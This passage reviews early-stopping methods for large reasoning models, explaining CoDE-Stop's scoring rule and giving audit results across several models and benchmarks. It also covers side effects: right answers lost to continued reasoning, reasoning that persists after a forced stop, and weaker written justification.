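The left side extends the latest change in confidence by one more step. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 gives 0.4, which is a bad sign, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.7, which isn't. Each bad sign adds ln(T/Tᵢ) + 1 to a running score, where T is the current length of the trace and Tᵢ is its length when the bad sign occurred. The formula gives earlier bad signs more weight because confidence tends to rise late in a trace even when the answer is wrong. With bad signs after 500 and 1,000 tokens, the score after 2,000 tokens is 2.39 + 1.69 = 4.08.

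Across four groups of benchmarks, CoDE-Stop reduced Qwen3-4B's token use by 29% and its accuracy from 78.4% to 76.9%. DEER, which has no rule for giving up, reduced token use by 25% and scored 77.4%, so the improvement over DEER was small. With Qwen3-14B, CoDE-Stop reduced token use by 43%, but accuracy fell from 83.3% to 78.1% overall and from 65.2% to 54.2% on GPQA-Diamond. Hosseini and colleagues describe the performance as comparable, but the 11-point loss on GPQA-Diamond is too large for that description.

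Part of CoDE-Stop's success comes from trace length alone. Rescaling the weights so that longer traces did not get higher scores almost eliminated the savings. A simpler rule, DEER with a 40-step limit, also saved many tokens on wrong traces, although CoDE-Stop saved more at the same accuracy.

Giving up on a problem can miss a correct answer that more reasoning would have produced. After 384 tokens, the ages problem looks unsolvable, with answers of 99, 99, 112 and 119, but the right answer appears at the next interruption. The lost-correct risk includes such cases, so the same calibration procedure can limit them. Another method, Conformal Thinking, calibrates two thresholds, one for stopping when confidence is high and one for giving up.

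CoDE-Stop returns an answer in both situations. An annotated record should show which condition ended the reasoning. Otherwise, an answer may be labeled "final" when the model gave it only because the software had estimated that further reasoning was unlikely to produce a better one.

### How ten methods performed in the same test

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (November 2026) audited ten methods on five models and eight benchmarks. The researchers generated each full trace once and replayed it for every method, so differences in the traces didn't affect the comparison. They counted all generated tokens, including those for provisional answers.

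TITE measures a method's efficiency against a choice made with hindsight, which uses the smallest of 12 token limits that produced a right answer. The comparison covers a series of accuracy levels between answering without reasoning and choosing with hindsight. At each level, the ratio is the number of tokens needed with hindsight divided by the number the method needed, or 0 if the method never reached that level. TITE is the average of these ratios, so 1 is the best possible score.

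These are some of the results on mathematics and science, with accuracy first and TITE in brackets:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice with hindsight | 89.4% | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 80.2% | 76.6% |
| No reasoning | 38.1% | 46.9% | 26.9% |
| Statistical Early Exit | 82.4% (0.19) | 80.2% (0.15) | 76.6% (0.20) |
| DEER | 77.3% (0.38) | 68.6% (0.22) | 72.7% (0.36) |
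| PUMA | 79.9% (0.28) | 65.1% (0.11) | 73.8% (0.29) |
| CoDE-Stop | 60.1% (0.25) | 53.2% (0.12) | 50.8% (0.30) |
| TERMINATOR | 45.0% (0.09) | 57.2% (0.08) | 28.6% (0.02) |

Statistical Early Exit, which measures how often the model expresses uncertainty, kept nearly all the accuracy but saved few tokens. DEER was more efficient but less accurate. No method was best throughout, and the highest TITE in the audit was 0.47. However, the hindsight choice is a very demanding standard because it allows up to 12 attempts at every question and counts any success, including a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question.

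CoDE-Stop and TERMINATOR did far worse in the audit than in their own papers, and differences in set-up probably explain much of this. The audit used a limit of 1.0 for CoDE-Stop's trouble score. Under the original formula, every bad sign adds at least 1 to the score, so a single bad sign would end the reasoning. Hosseini and colleagues had adjusted the limit to the typical length of traces on each benchmark.

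For TERMINATOR, the auditors trained new classifiers on mathematics alone and labelled the stopping points differently. In the audit, TERMINATOR mainly stopped too early. Lack of training on other subjects doesn't fully explain this, because Nagle and colleagues found that unfamiliar tasks mostly delayed stopping. The new labels or thresholds may be responsible. The audit is therefore better evidence that these methods are hard to transfer than that the original versions don't work.

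Results were worse outside mathematics and science. On programming, the best TITE was below 0.15 for four of the five models. On two tests of factual accuracy, Qwen3.5-4B scored 56.9% with full reasoning and 52.4% with no reasoning. With DEER, which stops reasoning partway, it scored 46.5% and used more tokens than with no reasoning.

#### Right answers that become wrong

The audit also measured how often a model loses a right answer by continuing to reason. When one method stopped with a right answer, the researchers checked the answers of methods that stopped later on the same trace. Between 0.8% and 20.6% of these later answers were wrong, depending on the model and benchmark.

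Some of these changes are random because the model chooses its words partly by chance. To allow for this, the researchers sampled eight answers at each of many random points in a trace. Accuracy still fell between earlier and later points by more than chance would explain, but the excess averaged only 1.2 percentage points. It was 3.6 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In one example, the model first marked two options as correct, then generated a possible exception for trade secrets and rejected one of them. Its accuracy did not recover at later interruptions.

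A provisional answer can also change when the written reasoning doesn't. In 23 of the 56 reversals the researchers examined in detail, the trace still favoured the same answer. The interruption may therefore cause some of the instability, so a sequence of provisional answers is an imperfect record of how the model's reasoning developed.

#### Reasoning after a forced stop

Inserting the closing marker doesn't always end the reasoning. In nearly half of the early exits with Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer contained signs that the model was still reasoning, such as "wait", "hmm" or a new reasoning marker. Gemma 4 E4B showed such signs in about 20% of its earliest exits, and gpt-oss-20b showed almost none. Searching for these words can mistake an ordinary "actually" for renewed reasoning. When the model does keep reasoning, it uses up some of the saved tokens and puts intermediate results in the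 final answer, where a user may take them as settled.

#### Right answers with weaker support

A model that stops reasoning early can give the right answer without having written down enough to justify it. One study compared four early-stopping methods with full reasoning on four models and four benchmarks. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rated how well the retained reasoning supported the answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. Among correct answers, early stopping scored lower than full reasoning in 63 of the 64 comparisons. Excluding TERMINATOR, whose results varied greatly, early stopping usually lowered the score by 5 to 13 points on MMLU-Pro and by 10 to 32 on TruthfulQA.

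Min and colleagues found a more favourable result for PUMA using a different judge. Its shortened traces scored 54.8 for justification, compared with 51.8 for full reasoning, although they were slightly less complete. PUMA stops the reasoning only after it repeats itself, which probably helps preserve the main argument. The audit's comparison of justifications did not include PUMA.

Neither study tests whether the visible text is faithful. But an annotated record that doesn't support its answer is a practical problem even when the answer is right. If a model stops after guessing 109, a reader who doubts the answer may find no entries to check it against.
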